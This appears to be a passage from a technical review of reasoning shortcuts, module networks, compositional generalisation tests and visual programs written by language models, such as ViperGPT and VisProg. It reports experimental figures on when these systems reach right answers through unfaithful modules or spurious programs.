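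Takemura and colleagues show that swapping pairs of concepts and checking whether the rules still hold doesn't find every shortcut. Suppose the rules require only that the second output be one more than the first and the third be one more than the second, with 0 following 2. Then (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all work, but swapping two values in any of them breaks a rule.

Their algorithm searches for alternative assignments and adds rules until only the intended one is left. In good cases, the number of labels needed to identify the right assignment grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives. In the worst case, people have to label every output whose meaning is in doubt.

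### Remedies and what they miss

The 2026 introduction by Marconato and colleagues compares the main remedies:

| Remedy | What it works against | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for concepts | wrong readings of the labelled combinations | errors on combinations without labels |
| A second task with the same concepts | readings that fail on the second task | readings that suit both tasks |
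| Rebuilding the input from the concepts | reading two digits as the same digit | one-to-one swaps of digits |
| Reading each object separately | confusing one object's properties with another's | the XOR flip |
| Spreading predictions over all concepts | using only a few concepts | swaps, and there is no guarantee of fewer shortcuts |

A second task has to be chosen carefully. For a training set with only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, they propose that the network also predict the products, 20 and 6, and write that only the intended reading then works. But a network could still read every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4, since neither addition nor multiplication depends on the order of the digits. Adding an example such as 5 + 5 = 10 would rule out this swap.

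Rebuilding the input works for handwritten digits but is hard for photographs of streets, where a few concepts can't determine the background. Reading objects separately requires locating them first. Editing the rules can also help, but not with addition, where the rules are already correct.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, need very few labels. For each concept, they average the network's internal vectors for the labelled examples to get a prototype. The network then assigns probabilities to concepts according to the distance between a new input's vector z and each prototype:

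`p(concept i) = exp(−‖z − prototypeᵢ‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − prototypeⱼ‖²)`

An ordinary network can learn to read the labelled 4 correctly and misread all the other 4s. With prototypes, a picture that the network represents similarly to the labelled 4 also gets a high probability of being a 4, so the network could misread the other 4s only if it represented them quite differently.

They tested this on a version of MNIST-Addition in which only some combinations of digits occur. The table shows how well DeepProbLog identified the digits, measured by F1 averaged over the ten digits:

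| Remedy | Concept F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.04 |
| Rebuilding the input | 0.07 |
| Spreading predictions | 0.01 |
| Labels for every 4 and every 9 | 0.01 |
| Spreading predictions, plus labels for every 4 and every 9 | 0.96 |
| Pretraining on one labelled picture per digit and over 150 altered copies | 0.55 |
| Prototypes from one labelled picture per digit | 0.96 |

Neither spreading predictions nor labelling two digits worked alone, but using both did. With another method of combining networks and logic, using both reached only 0.31, while prototypes reached 0.98.

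The gains depend on the task. On photographs from a driving dataset, with 126 labelled images, prototypes raised concept F1 only from 0.08 to 0.16, and the results varied by about 0.15 in either direction. On a task with coloured shapes, F1 was 0.94 when every concept had a labelled example, 0.65 when one concept had none, and 0.42 when two had none. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the network's vectors for each concept form a separate cluster, which is plausible for handwritten digits but much less so for a concept like "the road is clear".

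Takemura and Inoue propose connecting each output of the network to one specific logical statement, and report fewer shortcuts than with methods that use softer connections. But for the task with four sums, their printed rules also effectively label the digits. The rule for a sum of 5 requires the network to read the first picture as 2 and the second as 3. Some of the improvement on that task may therefore come from these labels.

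They also describe a shortcut that involves no confusion between concepts. A network has no labelled examples of the digit 6, but it has a rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule by never reading an upside-down picture as a 9, and it then learns nothing about what a 6 looks like.

When shortcuts can't be removed, it still helps to know which concepts they affect. The 2026 introduction describes BEARS, a method that trains an ensemble of networks, usually five to ten, to answer correctly while reading the concepts differently from one another. In the driving example, the networks would agree about green lights but disagree about pedestrians and red lights. Averaging their outputs makes the system uncertain about pedestrians and red lights, so people know to label those concepts.

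A single network often can't express this kind of uncertainty. For a picture of the bits 1 and 0, labelled with their XOR, it should give half its probability to (1, 0) and half to (0, 1). But if it predicts each bit independently with a probability of 0.5, it gives 0.25 to each of the four possible pairs, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which imply the wrong label. Training on the label therefore pushes it to become certain of one reading, which may be wrong.

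### When the later steps are learned too

Module networks have more freedom than these systems because they also learn the steps that use the concepts. Marconato and colleagues use the term "joint reasoning shortcut" for cases where a model produces the right labels with wrong concepts, wrong rules or both. For example, if `find[dogs]` returns only black dogs and `filter[black]` does nothing, both the concept and the rule are wrong, but the final output is still correct.

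Labelling the concepts doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a system has to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and its training data contains every type of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. The system correctly reads even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, but it could still learn to subtract the second number from the first. It would then correctly get 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it would get −1, which isn't a valid answer.

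Concept bottleneck models have this structure. They predict a set of named concepts, usually after training with labels for them, and a learned final layer turns the predictions into an answer. Leakage can occur here too, through the exact values the model gives the concepts.

Suppose the only concept in a driving model is `red_light`, but the car also has to stop for pedestrians. When there is no red light, the model could output 0.01 if the road is clear and 0.10 if someone is crossing. Both values correctly mean "no red light", so the concept's accuracy is perfect, but the final layer can learn to stop at anything above 0.05. Someone looking at the display will see that the car stopped with a 10% probability of a red light, and will learn nothing about the pedestrian. Passing on only "yes" or "no" would prevent this, but then the model could stop for pedestrians only by reporting a red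 light that wasn't there.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that learned concept values do carry such extra information, and that the natural remedies don't fully prevent it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) found that the parts of the input the concept predictions depended on didn't correspond to anything meaningful. More recent models often get their concept labels from large pretrained models instead of people, which is cheaper. But Marconato and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which those pretrained models failed to identify some basic visual concepts, so the labels may be wrong.

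### Questions that need only one step

A module can also fail to learn its function because the questions don't require that function. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem in HotpotQA, a collection of questions meant to require facts from two documents. A model designed to reason in a single step scored 67 F1, about as well as the best multi-step models of the time. People could answer more than 80% of the questions without all the paragraphs the intended reasoning required.

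Marconato and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the city in the Orange Free State where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. The intended reasoning is to identify the author as J. R. R. Tolkien and then find his birthplace, Bloemfontein. But if Bloemfontein is the only Orange Free State city in the documents, a model can choose it without knowing who wrote the book.

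In a module network, `find` should locate Tolkien and `relocate` should move from him to the city. If `relocate` can identify Bloemfontein from the words "Orange Free State" alone, the answer is right whatever `find` returns, so training on that answer can't correct `find`. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help, but directly labeling the linking entity would, and Jiang and Bansal trained their first `Find` module this way.

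## Does a compositional structure make a model generalise better?

Testing a network on new combinations of familiar steps should expose modules that don't do what their names describe. If `find[dogs]` finds every dog and `filter[brown]` keeps the brown things, the network can count brown dogs even if no training question combined those two words. But if `find[dogs]` returns only black dogs, the network will miss the brown ones. Researchers call success on such combinations systematic generalisation. It would be indirect evidence that the modules match their names, and the test wouldn't require labels for the modules' outputs.

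### New colours and longer questions

Johnson and colleagues tested their module network on CoGenT, the version of CLEVR in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing. Its accuracy fell from 96.6% on the training colours to 73.7% on the swapped ones. The accuracy of the best network without modules fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. The module network therefore still scored higher overall, but not on questions that asked for an object's shape or colour.

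The modules were at fault here. Johnson and colleagues point out that if a network never sees a red cube, nothing in its training forces it to learn that "red" refers to colour and not to shape. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) later gave the same kind of modules gold programs, which ruled out parser errors, and accuracy still fell from 97.9% to 72.7%. Accuracy on questions about an object's shape was only 37%. Spheres could have any colour in both sets of scenes, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), so a network that recognised spheres but inferred cubes and cylinders from their colours would get about a third of these questions right.

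Johnson and colleagues then trained their network further on 30,000 questions about scenes with the swapped colours. Accuracy on those scenes rose to 92.7%, but accuracy on the original scenes fell to 76.1%. A module that had learned what "red" means would have worked on both sets of scenes. The researchers expect that training on both sets together would avoid the loss.

In their other test, they trained the network on questions with short programs, mostly under 16 steps, and tested it on longer ones. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 55.3%, below the 64.3% of a network without modules. This time the main fault was that the program generator produced programs that were too short. One question was whether there were more matte blocks in front of a small yellow cylinder than red rubber spheres to the left of a large red shiny cylinder. The generator left out the spheres and compared the blocks with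 the large red shiny cylinders.

To confirm this, Johnson and colleagues kept the modules fixed and retrained only the generator, using answers to both short and long questions. Accuracy on long questions rose to 77.8%, still well below the 95.6% on short questions. The modules could evidently run many longer programs once the generator wrote them.

### Every pair of letters

CLEVR questions vary in many ways at once, which makes failures hard to trace. In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) built a much simpler test called SQOOP. Each picture contains five characters from a set of 36 letters and digits, and each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another. There are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

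Both characters are always in the picture. If the answer to "Is A left of B?" is no, the picture also contains something else to the left of B and something else to the right of A. A network therefore has to locate both characters and compare their positions.

In the hardest version, each character has only one partner when it comes first in a training question. For example, A might be followed only by K. Training then covers 144 questions, with about 7,000 pictures for each. The test covers the other 4,896, which use the same characters and relations but in new pairs.

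The module networks used three modules, one for each character and one for the relation, and connected them in three ways:

| Layout | "Is A left of B?" |
|---|---|
| Tree | `left_of(A(image), B(image))` |
| Chain | `left_of(B(A(image)))` |
| Chain with shortcuts | `left_of(B(A(image, image), image), image)` |

The tree answered almost every new question correctly. The chain did barely better than guessing, although it had no trouble when training included every pair. Giving the image to each module in the chain helped a lot, but the chain with shortcuts still did only about as well as networks without modules. Of those, MAC made 13.7% errors and FiLM 34.7%. (FiLM uses a summary of the question to rescale and shift the image features at each layer.)

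The likely reason is that the module for B receives different inputs in the two designs. In the tree it receives only the picture, so it has to do the same thing whichever character comes first in the question. In the chain it receives the output of another character's module, and training connects it to very few of those modules, so the training data doesn't determine what it should do with output from the others. When Bahdanau and colleagues trained the chain five times, the five networks agreed on new pairs hardly more often than chance.

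MAC can learn the same separation without being built for it. In 3 of 15 runs its error rate was only about 0.5%, and in successful runs one of its steps concentrated on the first character and another on the second. The tree makes this separation every time, which is good evidence that structure helps, although a person had to choose the tree.

### Learning the layout

Bahdanau and colleagues next let training choose between the tree and the chain. The network runs both layouts and averages their answers, weighted by a learned probability:

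`p(yes) = p(tree) × p(yes | tree) + p(chain) × p(yes | chain)`

The table gives averages over five runs on the hardest version of SQOOP. The modules had either separate weights for each word, like Johnson and colleagues' modules, or mostly shared weights, like Hu and colleagues' `find` module.

| Modules | Initial p(tree) | Final p(tree) | Errors on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9% |
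| Separate weights | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% |
| Separate weights | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| Shared weights | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5% |
| Shared weights | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| Shared weights | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

When each character had one partner and training started with a 10% preference for the tree, the average preference did not move towards the tree in any setup. Bahdanau and colleagues consider 10% a generous start, since a harder task would have far more than two possible layouts. With one partner, both layouts can fit the training answers, so those answers do little to favour the layout that generalises. With 18 partners and the same start, three of the five runs with separate weights moved to the tree, but the runs with shared weights did not.

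The runs with 1.6% errors are odd because they never settled on a layout. When Bahdanau and colleagues tested the tree and chain separately, the tree was right about 99% of the time and the chain about 60%. If the tree has a weight of 0.56 and gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, it contributes 0.55 to the average, so the network answers correctly even if the chain gives the wrong answer a probability of 1. The overall accuracy of 98.4% therefore doesn't show that the chain, which had nearly half the weight, was close to guessing.

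In another experiment, the tree was fixed, but each module learned which words of the question to attend to. With one partner per character, errors averaged 27.2%. With two partners, nine of ten runs were nearly perfect, though many of these networks had not separated the words cleanly. Of the attention a module gave to the two characters, 60% might go to one and 40% to the other. Good generalisation usually required clean separation when each character had one partner, but with two partners it was a much weaker sign that the network had separated the words cleanly.

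### How finely to divide the work

A designer also has to decide how much each module should cover. One module could handle every step, with a different input vector for each, or each word could have its own module. D'Amario and colleagues tried both, as well as a compromise with one module for all colours, another for all shapes, and so on. They also varied the image encoder, the part that turns pixels into features, which most module networks share across all steps.

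D'Amario and colleagues tested the designs on handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and brightness, giving 450 combinations. All the designs scored close to 100% on combinations from training, but much lower on new ones when training had covered few combinations. The best designs had a separate image encoder for each group of steps, and the gap between designs reached about 15 percentage points. In the tasks where they tried ten times as many training images of the same combinations, the extra images did not help.

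On CoGenT, again with gold programs, grouped image encoders raised accuracy on the swapped colours from 73.2% to 77.3% but lowered it on the training colours from 98.0% to 94.4%. Accuracy at naming shapes rose from 40% to 52%, while accuracy at judging whether two objects had the same shape fell from 89% to 79%. Both shape accuracies should have improved if the new encoders had simply helped the modules learn what shapes are.

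D'Amario and colleagues also made SQOOP harder by putting only the two characters from the question in each training picture. The tree's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 84% with shared weights and 88.5% with separate ones. If D appears only with G in training, a module can find D by detecting whatever isn't G, which fails when D appears with another character. The tree stops the module for D from depending on the other word in the question, but the module can still depend on the other character in the picture.

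### Familiar phrases in new places

*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested the same ability on CLEVR's more complicated questions. CLEVR uses phrases like "the same size as the red object" only in certain kinds of question, and CLOSURE puts them in seven new kinds. One kind uses such a phrase after "or", for example to count everything that is either a cube or a cylinder the same size as the red object. In CLEVR, "or" joins only simple descriptions and descriptions of position. The images come from CLEVR, so only the questions are new.

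The table shows three of the seven tests. Each cell gives accuracy on the most similar CLEVR questions, followed by accuracy on the new questions. The vector modules are a new design.

| System | Counting with "or" | Naming a property, with "and" | Comparing two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 95.3% → 75.2% | 98.9% → 63.7% | 99.2% → 65.3% |
| NS-VQA | 100% → 69.5% | 100% → 33.3% | 100% → 96.1% |
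| Modules of Johnson and colleagues, gold programs | 94.4% → 44.8% | 99.0% → 64.9% | 99.2% → 90.7% |
| Vector modules, gold programs | 92.7% → 91.5% | 98.1% → 86.3% | 99.4% → 98.5% |
| Vector modules, generated programs | 92.7% → 64.9% | 98.1% → 32.5% | 99.4% → 95.3% |

NS-VQA runs its programs with ordinary code, and its image component sees familiar images, so its lost accuracy comes from the parser. Johnson and colleagues' modules were given gold programs, so their lost accuracy comes from the modules themselves. They scored 44.8% on counting the objects that match either side of an "or", although every step in the program was familiar from training. Modules that did the jobs they are named for should have succeeded, so this failure is stronger evidence that they don't do those jobs than a high score would be that they do.

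Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the large feature maps these modules pass to one another were hurting generalisation. Their vector modules receive the image directly, but reduce each output to a single vector by keeping only the largest value of each feature across all positions. Giving the old modules the image, or making them share weights, did not have the same effect, so the benefit seems to come from the smaller output. That fits the earlier evidence about leakage, since a smaller output has less room for information that is useful only in module combinations seen in training.

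The change makes the modules easier to recombine but no easier to inspect, because a vector has no positions and a reader can't lay it over the picture to see which objects a `filter` kept. A reader can do this with the masks of Mascharka and colleagues, but their network still misjudged shapes when the colours were swapped.

These results also seem to conflict with SQOOP, where similar modules generalised almost perfectly when arranged in a tree. Bahdanau and colleagues do not resolve the discrepancy. One difference is that every SQOOP question has the same layout, and the relation module always receives the outputs of two character modules. CLOSURE combines steps in ways not seen in training, so it tests whether a module can use output from modules it was never paired with.

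A few training examples often restored accuracy on the new kinds of question. With 36 examples of each kind, including gold programs, NS-VQA reached essentially 100% on all seven tests. When it had to infer programs from answers, it did almost as well on six tests, but reached only 51.2% on the questions with "and", because its search usually failed to find a correct program. MAC reached 93% on those questions from the same examples. It has no program to search for, so it can learn from every answer.

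### Do more faithful modules generalise better?

Subramanian and colleagues had networks with different faithfulness scores, so they could test this directly. For photographs, they held out programs in three ways. The first split trained on programs of up to seven steps and tested on longer ones. The second trained on programs with at most one `filter` and tested on those with two or more. The third trained on programs that never used `filter` and `with-relation` together and tested on those that did. They compared the layer counter, the sum counter, and the graph counter with both remedies.

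The more faithful networks did not generalise better. The network with the layer counter, whose modules had the lowest faithfulness score, tended to generalise best. This makes sense if the layer counter gets most of the answer from the image features, because a new arrangement of modules would then have little effect on the answer.

The result on text was the opposite. Subramanian and colleagues trained a network on questions that needed a maximum or "greater than", and tested it on questions that needed a minimum or "less than". It had gold programs throughout. The network scored 32.3 F1 when trained on answers alone, and 78.3 when also trained on labels for module outputs.

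Here the test exposes a `find` module that has learned to pick out the longest touchdown by itself. When a question asks for the shortest, such a module passes only the longest to `find-min-num`, which then returns the wrong touchdown. The labels make `find` less likely to learn this.

A generalisation test can therefore detect drift if the new questions need information that the drifted module has discarded and the network has no other way to get the answer. Even then, modules can pass with the wrong outputs. Suppose every character module in the SQOOP tree marked the spot just to the right of its character. Anyone who looked at the marks would see that they were all in the wrong place, but the relation module would compare two marks shifted by the same distance. It would therefore answer all 5,040 questions correctly, except perhaps when a character was near the edge of a picture.

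*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes networks trained on a bell-shaped function of two inputs, which is naturally computed by squaring each input and then combining the squares. A network with a separate module for each input generalised to new combinations of inputs, while fully connected networks did not. But its modules matched the squares only up to a scale factor and a constant. A module that outputs 2x² + 3 instead of x² works just as well if later layers undo the change. With a change like this, the output of a module called `square` or `count` would be the wrong number.

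### Networks without named modules

Recent experiments show that ordinary networks can also succeed on new combinations, so this success alone does not favour module networks. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained plain feedforward networks on artificial tasks that each combined a few parts from a fixed set. As the number of training tasks and the size of the network grew, the networks learned to perform combinations held out from training. With 16 parts combined up to three at a time, they explained 95–100% of the variation in the correct outputs on new combinations. A linear formula could also identify from the network's internal activity which parts a task used, although the network was not built from parts.

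Scale helped only when the training tasks covered the parts well. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found something similar for images in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* A standard image network benefited from more varied combinations but not from more pictures of the same ones. DINO and CLIP, two families of large pretrained image models, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

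Large language models also have mixed results. In *COGITAO* (2025), which tests sequences of transformations on coloured grids, Gemini 3 Pro and o3 did reasonably well on familiar combinations but much worse on new ones. Both models did better when the prompt named a transformation, such as "rotate90", than when it used a code such as "t1", so some of their success came from what they had already learned about the names. Both have since had successors, and the gr&#8203;id tasks are only loosely comparable to questions about pictures. For semantic parsing, *Compositional-ARC* (2025) cites one study in which language models did poorly at combining familiar pieces of database queries, and another in which they generalised well when prompted to break the problem into parts.

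The closest recent counterpart to SQOOP is *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained very small transformers to match one-dimensional pictures, each with ten positions, with captions such as "3 is on the left of 7". The networks saw some objects only by themselves in training, and the test paired those objects with one another. Accuracy became high as the training pairs included more different objects, while varying the objects' positions made little difference. This test is easier than the hardest version of SQOOP because training included every pairing of the other objects.

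The networks told left from right with high accuracy. To find out how, Yamamoto and colleagues examined a simplified network. One of its four attention heads, the components that select which parts of the input to use, favoured whichever object was further right, regardless of what it was. The researchers traced this to an interaction between the network's vectors for objects and positions. When they removed that interaction, the network's accuracy at telling left from right fell nearly to chance.

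## Do programs written by language models have the same weaknesses?

Modules in a module network can stop doing the tasks they are named for because they are trained together on the answers they help produce. From late 2022, researchers avoided this by having a language model write a program that calls ready-made models to find objects or answer questions about an image. Nobody trains these models together, which removes the main cause of the problem, but a program can still reach a right answer for a wrong reason in other ways.

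### A program in ordinary code

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, a system that prompted the language model GPT-3 with up to 24 questions and their hand-written programs. GPT-3 then wrote a program for a new question without access to the image. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) instead gave Codex, a language model trained on code, a description of the available functions, and Codex wrote Python that called them.

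Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, print a program of this kind for counting black cats. With "dog" in place of "cat", it would run like this on the imagined photograph of two black dogs, a brown dog, a black cat and a red ball:

| Line of code | What runs | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| `image_patch = ImagePatch(image)` | Python prepares the photograph for searching | the whole photograph |
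| `dog_patches = image_patch.find('dog')` | GLIP, an object detector, looks for dogs | three crops, one per dog |
| `black_dog_patches = [p for p in dog_patches if p.verify_property('dog', 'black')]` | X-VLM, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, checks each crop | the two crops of black dogs |
| `return len(black_dog_patches)` | Python counts the crops | 2 |

A person can look at every result in the right-hand column. The last line can get its number only from the list of crops, whereas the layer counter in Subramanian and colleagues' network could also use the image features.

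### What separate training removes

In a module network, a `find[dogs]` that returned only the black dogs could be easier to train than one that returned them all. ViperGPT avoids this problem because GLIP was trained beforehand to find objects and doesn't learn from ViperGPT's answers. GLIP also receives only the word "dog", so it can't use the word "black" from the question, as `find[llamas]` probably used "eating". The language model that writes the program doesn't learn from the answers either, so a wrong program that happens to give the right answer isn't reinforced.

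Surís and colleagues cite the poor faithfulness of earlier modules as a reason for their design, which they say "guarantees faithfulness by construction". The guarantee holds for the code, because the printed steps produce the answer. It doesn't cover what happens inside a function, so if `find('dog')` returns a cushion, the program counts the cushion as a dog.

Pretrained models make such mistakes regularly. According to *Self Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis* (2024), a detector may easily find a "white mug" but have difficulty finding a "microwaveable mug", and a question-answering model may answer "is the car blue?" correctly but fail on "is the car not blue?" The language model needs information about these limits to write a program that works, and it usually doesn't have it.

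Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 examples per task to see where VisProg went wrong. On GQA's questions about photographs, wrong programs were the leading cause of errors and affected 16% of the examples. On NLVR2's true-or-false sentences, the question-answering model was a bigger problem, and they estimated that a better one could add up to 24 points of accuracy. When Wan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write VisProg's programs three years later, the programs caused very few of the errors, so language models had evidently improved at writing them. Neither count includes wrong programs that gave right answers.

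### A module that can answer the whole question

ViperGPT has a function called `simple_query`, which sends a question about an image to BLIP-2, a general question-answering model. Surís and colleagues meant it for questions that don't divide any further, such as "What animal is this?" But nothing prevents the language model from writing

`return image_patch.simple_query("How many black dogs are there?")`

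This is a bypass, like the catch-all module in the text networks. Anyone who reads the program can at least see that it has only one step, but the program doesn't show how BLIP-2 counted the dogs.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured how much ViperGPT depends on BLIP-2. Surís and colleagues had chosen different modules for each benchmark, so Khandelwal and colleagues first ran ViperGPT with all its image modules available every time. They then removed BLIP-2, or removed everything else:

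| System | VQAv2 | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone, asked the whole question | 64.8 | 51.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 |
| ViperGPT, all modules | 63.9 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 |
| ViperGPT, BLIP-2 as the only module | 61.0 | 45.5 | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| ViperGPT, without BLIP-2 | 55.0 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 44.9 |

ViperGPT with all its modules had no overall advantage over BLIP-2 alone. With BLIP-2 as its only module, it kept 92% of its score on average. Khandelwal and colleagues report 95%, apparently by taking the better of two prompts on each benchmark, and conclude that BLIP-2 seems to account for most of ViperGPT's performance. A program can also ask BLIP-2 several smaller questions and combine the answers in Python, so this result doesn't show that most programs simply passed on the whole question.

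The result in the bottom row, which seems to point the other way, depends on how answers are scored. ViperGPT kept 84% of its score without BLIP-2 when a language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, as in the table. Under the benchmarks' own rules, which compare the wording of answers, it kept only about 44%, and its score on OK-VQA fell from 37.2 to 7.7. The result for BLIP-2 as the only module is more reliable because it is about the same under both methods.

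As general models improved, dividing a question into steps stopped helping accuracy. Three of these studies asked a model whole GQA questions and also used the same model inside programs:

| Study | General model | Whole question | Inside programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kembhavi | ViLT | 47.8% | 50.5% |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | BLIP-2 | 51.1% | 52.6% |
| Wan and colleagues | InternVL1.5 | 63.2% | 56.3% |

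The rows use different samples and scoring methods, so only the comparison within each row is fair. The program gained 2.7 points with ViLT and lost 6.9 with InternVL1.5. Anyone who tunes such a system only for accuracy now has good reason to send the whole question to the general model. The 2.7-point gain came from a majority vote over five runs with different example programs, so one program doesn't fully explain the answer. The best single run reported gained 2.2 points.

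### Testing programs on generated pictures

A program can be spurious without any bypass. For example, a program for the question "Are there any plastic tables in the picture?" might return "yes" if it finds anything plastic or any table. It would be right on every photograph with a plastic table but wrong on those with a wooden table and no plastic one. Many of these errors could still be scored as correct if the expected answers came from a careless annotator.

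Checking the answer's type doesn't expose this program, because "yes" is the right type of answer whether or not the table is plastic. In *PropTest*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2024) did raise ViperGPT's accuracy on GQA by 6.0 points, to 46.1%, by having a language model write tests of properties such as the answer's data type.

Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, test what the program computes. Their method, ViUniT, has four steps:

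1. A language model reads the question and writes descriptions of possible pictures, each with the answer the question should have.
2. A selection procedure picks five descriptions that cover the different answers and differ as much as possible in content.
3. An image generator draws them.
4. Each of five candidate programs runs on the five pictures, and the program with the most right answers is used on the real photograph.

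Because the tests include both "yes" and "no", a program that always returns "yes" can't pass them all, as it could when all four images for an NLVR sentence had the label True. The supplement to the published version, *ViUniT* (2025), shows three candidates for the question about plastic tables:

| Program | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| looks for "plastic table" | 3 of 5 |
| looks for "plastic" and for "table", and accepts either | 3 of 5 |
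| looks for "table", then checks whether each one is plastic | 5 of 5 |

The first program expresses the question correctly, and a reader would probably approve it. But it returned "yes" for all five pictures, presumably because the detector accepted any table as a "plastic table". The tests therefore check the program and its modules together, which reading the code can't do.

### How many right answers came from wrong programs

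Panagopoulou and colleagues state in their abstract that 33% of the programs behind right answers were incorrect. In their introduction, they write that only 33% of 100 such programs were correct, but this must be a slip. They add that 70% of the incorrect programs, or 23% of the total, needed significant rewriting, and those figures agree only if about 33% of the programs were incorrect.

A more detailed evaluation gives lower figures. Two experienced programmers graded 100 programs that had answered GQA questions correctly without the tests, and 100 that the tests had selected. The grades ran from 0 for correct, through 1 for partially correct and 2 for incorrect, to 3 for irrelevant:

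| Average grade | Without tests | Selected by tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or better | 77% | 86% |
| 2 or worse | 14% | 5% |

The paper calls the programs in the top row "fully correct", although the row can include a program that both graders called partially correct. Between 14% and 33% of the right answers therefore came from wrong programs, depending on how strict one is. The graders also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on the four grades was only 0.24 for the programs without tests, and 0.59 when the grades were reduced to two.

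The tests seem to help, but the samples are small. The 9-point improvement in the top row has a 95% interval of about 11 points either way, so it could be due to chance, though the improvement in the bottom row is less likely to be. The remaining faults were also milder. With the tests, the most common fault changed from incorrect logic to a missing check, such as not checking whether a list is empty before taking its first item.

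The tests are often wrong. Three people judged 300 of them and found that the expected answer matched the picture in only 75% of cases, or 68% for GQA. The most common cause of a mismatch was an object the generator had left out. If errors are independent, all five tests for a GQA question are right only 15% of the time, so even a correct program will usually fail at least one. ViUniT therefore picks the highest-scoring program instead of requiring a perfect score.

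ViUniT's accuracy gain is a poor measure of how many spurious programs it removed. Across three benchmarks and two language models, it raised accuracy by an average of 11.4 points when every crash counted as a wrong answer. Many published systems instead pass the question to an end-to-end model when the program crashes. With that fallback, the gain was only 0.4 points for one language model and 3.2 for the other, so most of the 11.4 points came from choosing programs that ran.

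The fallback also bypasses the program, and you can't tell this from reading the program. It raised the average accuracy of programs by CodeLlama, one of the two models, from 35.1% to 48.3%, so about a quarter of the right answers came from a model that didn't use the program.

### Inspecting and replacing the parts

Defenders of these systems can point out that people find and repair faults in them more easily than in a single large network. Gupta and Kembhavi had users look at VisProg's intermediate results and reword instructions that had failed, such as changing "CEO of IBM" to "most recent CEO of IBM". The F1 score for naming people and objects in photographs rose from 63.7 to 75.7, and image-editing accuracy rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the system was scored on the same instructions that users had reworded, and the study had no comparison group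 that reworded them without seeing the intermediate results.

Surís and colleagues test whether a module matters by replacing its output with a default that carries no information, such as the whole image for `find`, and measuring how far accuracy falls. A drop in accuracy is direct evidence that the answer depends on the module, but it doesn't establish that the module does what its name describes. A `find` that consistently returned the wrong dogs could matter just as much.

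*SPARC* (2026) answers questions about electrical circuits in separate stages, with a standard circuit simulator doing the calculations. Its error analysis assigns each wrong answer to one cause. The most common, accounting for about 30% of wrong answers on both benchmarks, is that the language model writing the answer misread correct simulator output. A developer can use that finding to improve the system, but a user still has to compare the answer with the simulator's output, because a correct simulation doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

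Replacing a module doesn't always help, although Surís and colleagues expected that improving any module would directly improve the whole system. When Wan and colleagues replaced BLIP with InternVL1.5 in VisProg, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 56.3% on the GQA benchmark but fell from 44.9% to 40.6% on Open Images. Switching to a newer detector and a newer version of InternVL then left GQA accuracy almost unchanged, at 56.2%.

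### Tuning the parts on answers

Separate training no longer protects the modules if developers later tune them on final answers. This tuning can raise accuracy, but it again rewards modules for helping produce the right answer, even when they don't do their intended jobs.

The language model that writes the programs may write spurious ones. Panagopoulou and colleagues compared two rewards, one for right answers and one for passing generated tests. The test reward raised accuracy by 1.3 points more on average, without using any answer labels. It also led to fewer crashes, with one of the two language models' programs crashing in 4.7% of cases instead of 11.7%. The human graders didn't look at these programs, so we don't know whether rewarding right answers produced more spurious ones.

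For the modules, the risk is drift. VisProg normally keeps only the most probable result of each step, which prevents training from adjusting the modules gradually. Wan and colleagues keep all the possible results and their probabilities. If a program crops an object and then asks a question about the crop, the probability of an answer is

`p(answer) = Σ p(answer | crop k) × p(crop k)`

where the sum covers every box that the detector proposes. Ordinary rules of probability then combine the answers to the smaller questions. For "Is there either a laptop or a chair that is made of plastic?", with probabilities a for a plastic laptop and b for a plastic chair, the probability of "yes" is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

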